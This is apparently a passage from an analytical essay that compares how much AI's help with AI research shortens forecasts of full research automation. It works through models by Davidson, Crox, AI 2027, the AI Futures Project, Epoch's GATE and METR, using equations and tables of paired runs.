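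Davidson also gives a toy model that reproduces the result. Suppose that crossing the whole gap between no automation and full automation takes T years at a constant pace. With automation, the pace is 1/x times as fast when a share x of the gap remains. The time needed to cross the last share q is then

without automation: T × q

with automation: T × q² ÷ 2

The wait without automation is 2/q times as long as the wait with it. Going from 20% to 100% makes q 0.8, so automation shortens the wait by a factor of 2.5. If the wait without automation is 12 years, T is 15 years and the wait with automation is 4.8 years. The toy model leaves out diminishing returns and every other complication, so its close agreement with the full simulation may be partly luck.

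### Crox's 2030

Crox's update of Davidson's model with measured growth rates is usually quoted as giving 2030, which is the mean across aggressive, central and conservative scenarios. The central run gives late 2028 and combines two changes to the inputs. Faster growth alone moved the original date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement alone, on the grounds that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, moved it from 2040 to 2032.

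Crox did not publish the same run without feedback, but the inputs allow a rough version. Crox put the leading systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10^32. The gap is 5.3 orders of magnitude, and effective compute was growing about 12x a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude:

5.3 ÷ 1.08 = 4.9 years

That gives late 2029, or about a year later with the slowdown in compute and algorithms that Crox expected. Feedback therefore shifts the date by one to two years, much less than in Davidson's original.

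The effect is small because most of the acceleration comes shortly before the milestone. In Crox's central scenario, AI barely speeds up overall progress in 2026 and 2027, when it can do between a fifth and a half of AI research. The pace rises sharply only in 2028, once AI can do more than 80% of the research, and by then the milestone is less than a year away. Crox left AI's help out of the year-by-year projections until about a year before full automation, on the grounds that it made little difference.

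### The AI 2027 model

The pair of dates closest to a controlled test comes from Lifland's timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Its milestone is the superhuman coder, a higher bar than the automated coder. Such an AI would match a company that had 30 times its current number of programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

The model starts with an estimate of how long the remaining progress would take at the present pace, then simulates how quickly the field makes that progress. At each step, the overall pace is the average of the paces of compute and algorithmic progress. AI assistance speeds up only algorithmic progress. If it makes algorithmic progress four times as fast while compute progress stays at its usual pace, overall progress is (4 + 1) ÷ 2, or 2.5, times as fast.

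With feedback, the model's median date was about the end of 2028. In an online discussion of the forecast, a commenter guessed that removing the speedups before the superhuman coder would push the median to about the start of 2031, then ran the code without them and got March 2031. Feedback therefore brings the date forward by about 2.2 years. Counting from April 2025, when the scenario came out, the wait is 5.9 years without feedback and 3.7 years with it.

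The commenter ran the test to settle an argument about whether these speedups make a large difference to the forecast. A critic of the model thought most readers didn't know how much it relied on them. Both were partly right, because the superhuman coder still arrives in the early 2030s without the speedups, but the speedups shorten the wait by more than a third.

The critic also objected that turning off the explicit speedup does not remove all the feedback. Some of the model's other inputs, such as how quickly time horizons will double once AI does well on an existing set of research tasks, are judgements that may already account for help from AI. If so, the true baseline date is later than March 2031. One participant replied that this input would not change the result much, because most of the wait in the model comes from other steps. Still, any model with inputs set by judgement can have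 this problem, even with its explicit speedup turned off.

The model had two versions, one assuming that time horizons grow exponentially and the other that they grow superexponentially. The exponential version still included AI's contribution to research, so its horizons grew faster than exponentially too. It is therefore not a baseline without feedback, though its label could suggest that it is. Lifland and Kokotajlo later acknowledged that they should have made this clearer.

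### Why the AI Futures Project weakened the loop

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. With every input at its median, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributed about two years of this roughly five-year delay to a smaller effect from AI research assistance before the milestone.

One was that the old model ignored diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled the research effort going into algorithms, the old model made algorithms improve twice as fast for ever. In practice, faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The equation in METR's simpler model shows what difference this makes:

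dA/dt = R × A^(1−β)

Here R is total research effort, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose R was already growing just fast enough to keep A improving at a steady rate, and AI then doubles it. A improves twice as fast at first, but its growth rate gradually falls back to where it was. The gain levels off when algorithms are 2^(1/β) times as efficient as they would have been without the doubling, which is four times if β is 0.5. AI would have to keep increasing its contribution to research to sustain the doubled growth rate.

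The other reason was that the old model overestimated the research speedup from AI systems that fall short of the milestone. It assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder would provide half the eventual speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder sped research up 16-fold, AI halfway there would speed it up fourfold. The new model assigns these intermediate systems a smaller speedup. About half of this change comes from fixing a bug, and the rest from a less optimistic assumption.

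The other three years came from new estimates of the inputs, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and a limit on the compute available for experiments. That limit also weakens the feedback loop, because AI programmers cannot run experiments without chips. The project counts this limit separately, so the total reduction in the feedback effect may be more than two years.

These two years are the difference between two models' feedback effects, not the size of the effect in either model. Subtracting them from the 2.2 years in the paired run would wrongly suggest that almost no effect remains. The 2.2 years is a difference between medians across many simulations, while the two years is a difference between single runs with median inputs. The December dates all include feedback, so they do not show how large the effect is in the new model.

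### GATE and METR's simpler model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a compute-based forecast of AI progress with a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on AI. The AI Futures Project reports that with median inputs, GATE gives 2034 for AI that can do all tasks, but it doesn't report a date without research feedback. Isolating the effect of that feedback would require stopping AI from speeding up research while still letting it raise output and attract investment. Turning off all automation would also remove the feedback from investment, and so exaggerate the effect of research feedback.

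The simpler model that Kwa published at METR in February 2026 has a median of late 2032 for AI that can do more than 99% of AI research. Kwa does not report a run without feedback, but the model has only eight parameters, so one can be computed from its equations. Holding f, the share of tasks that AI can do, constant in the research equation removes the feedback, but f must still rise where it is used to measure when AI reaches the milestone.

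The table shows the results with each parameter set to the middle of Kwa's range. At these values, AI can do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026.

| AI's help with research | 99% automation | Feedback effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with AI's abilities | early 2033 | – |
| Stays at its January 2026 level | autumn 2033 | 9 months |
| None from January 2026 | end of 2033 | 10 months |

The feedback effect is small relative to a wait of almost eight years because the model gives labour much less weight than compute. By the time AI can do 99% of research tasks, the same number of people could put 62.5 times as much labour into each remaining task as in January 2026, but with the middle values this raises research output only 2.4-fold. Most of the progress comes from compute for experiments, which grows at the same rate with or without feedback. With labour's weight at the top of Kwa's range,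 the feedback effect rises to about 14 months.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that the middle values give labour too little weight. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backward from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, AI must multiply researchers' labour by the square of that, or 4 to 9. She raises the figure to about 10 because ideas have been getting harder to find during months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

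In Kwa's model, making algorithmic research 2.5 times faster takes about 76 times as much labour with the middle values, and about 14 times as much with the highest weight on labour. Only the second figure is close to the staff's own reports. This supports the 14-month effect over the 9-month one, although self-reports are weak evidence and the doubling is uncertain.

### Longer baselines leave more years to remove

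Feedback saves fewer years when the baseline wait is short, because there are fewer years to remove and less time for the feedback to build up. The next table shows this for three baseline waits, which correspond to gaps of 3, 6 and 12 orders of magnitude. It uses the growth rates from the basic example, 3.6x a year for compute and 3.0x for algorithms. The last two columns include diminishing returns, with β at 0.5.

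| Baseline wait | Years removed if algorithms improve twice as fast throughout | Years removed if AI doubles research effort once | Years removed if AI's multiplier on research effort doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5.8 years | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 11.6 years | 3.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

If the speedup is constant, the feedback effect is proportional to the length of the baseline. A single doubling of research effort removes at most about seven months, however long the baseline is, because its benefit levels off. If AI's help keeps increasing, the effect grows faster than the baseline. This last case is the most realistic, since each feedback model assumes that AI contributes more as its abilities improve.

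The pairs from the forecasting models fit this pattern only in part:

| Model and starting date | Baseline wait | Wait with feedback | Feedback effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 28 years | 21 years | 7 years |
| METR's simpler model, January 2026 | 7.8 years | 7.1 years | 0.7 years |
| *AI 2027* model, April 2025 | 5.9 years | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Crox, end of 2024 | 5 to 6 years | 4 years | 1 to 2 years |

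Davidson's model has by far the longest baseline and the largest effect. Crox used essentially the same model with faster growth and a lower requirement, and the effect fell to a year or two. METR's model has a longer baseline than the *AI 2027* model but a smaller effect, because it gives labour little weight and includes diminishing returns. The effect therefore cannot exceed the baseline, and its size within that limit depends on the assumptions about research.

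Davidson's report also compares his dates with Cotra's for different training requirements. For a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, the date moves from 2043 in Cotra's forecast to 2038 in Davidson's. For 10^36 FLOP it moves from 2050 to 2044, and for 10^39 from 2062 to 2050. The report lists the last difference as eight years, although its dates are 12 years apart. With either figure, the shift is larger when the baseline date is later, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. It also includes faster growth in spending, and Davidson assumed a wider gap between partial and full automation for the higher requirements, which lets AI start helping sooner.

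A baseline can also be short because AI is already close to the milestone. Feedback then removes fewer years but a larger share of the wait. In Davidson's toy model, going from 20% to 100% takes 12 years without automation and 4.8 with it, so automation removes 7.2 years, or 60% of the wait. Going from 60% to 100% takes 6 years without automation and 1.2 with it, so automation removes 4.8 years, or 80%.

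### Help that the trend already includes

Forecasts that extend recent trends have a further problem, because AI helped to produce those trends. The AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in mid-2026. Its model had treated the current pace of progress as what people would have achieved alone, so it underestimated how much effective compute each recent gain in ability had required. When the model then added AI's help to the forecast, it counted some of that help twice and predicted the automated coder too early. AI's help is no longer negligible, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

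The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's horizons in September 2026 and applies two doubling times, the measured 3.6 months and the rough estimate of 6.1 months without any AI help.

| Target | Without AI help | With AI help at its present level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | October 2027 | April 2027 | 5 months |
| One month at 80% | December 2028 | January 2028 | 11 months |
| One year at 80% | October 2030 | February 2029 | 20 months |
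| Three years at 80% | July 2031 | July 2029 | 24 months |

These differences show only part of the feedback effect, because AI's help will probably keep growing, and because changing the later growth rate cannot remove the help that went into GPT-6 Astra.

Feedback has little time left to change the nearest date. If AI doubled the pace of progress again at the start of December 2026, the date for a one-month 50% horizon would move up from April 2027 by only about two months, and the date for a one-year 80% horizon would move up from February 2029 by about 13 months.
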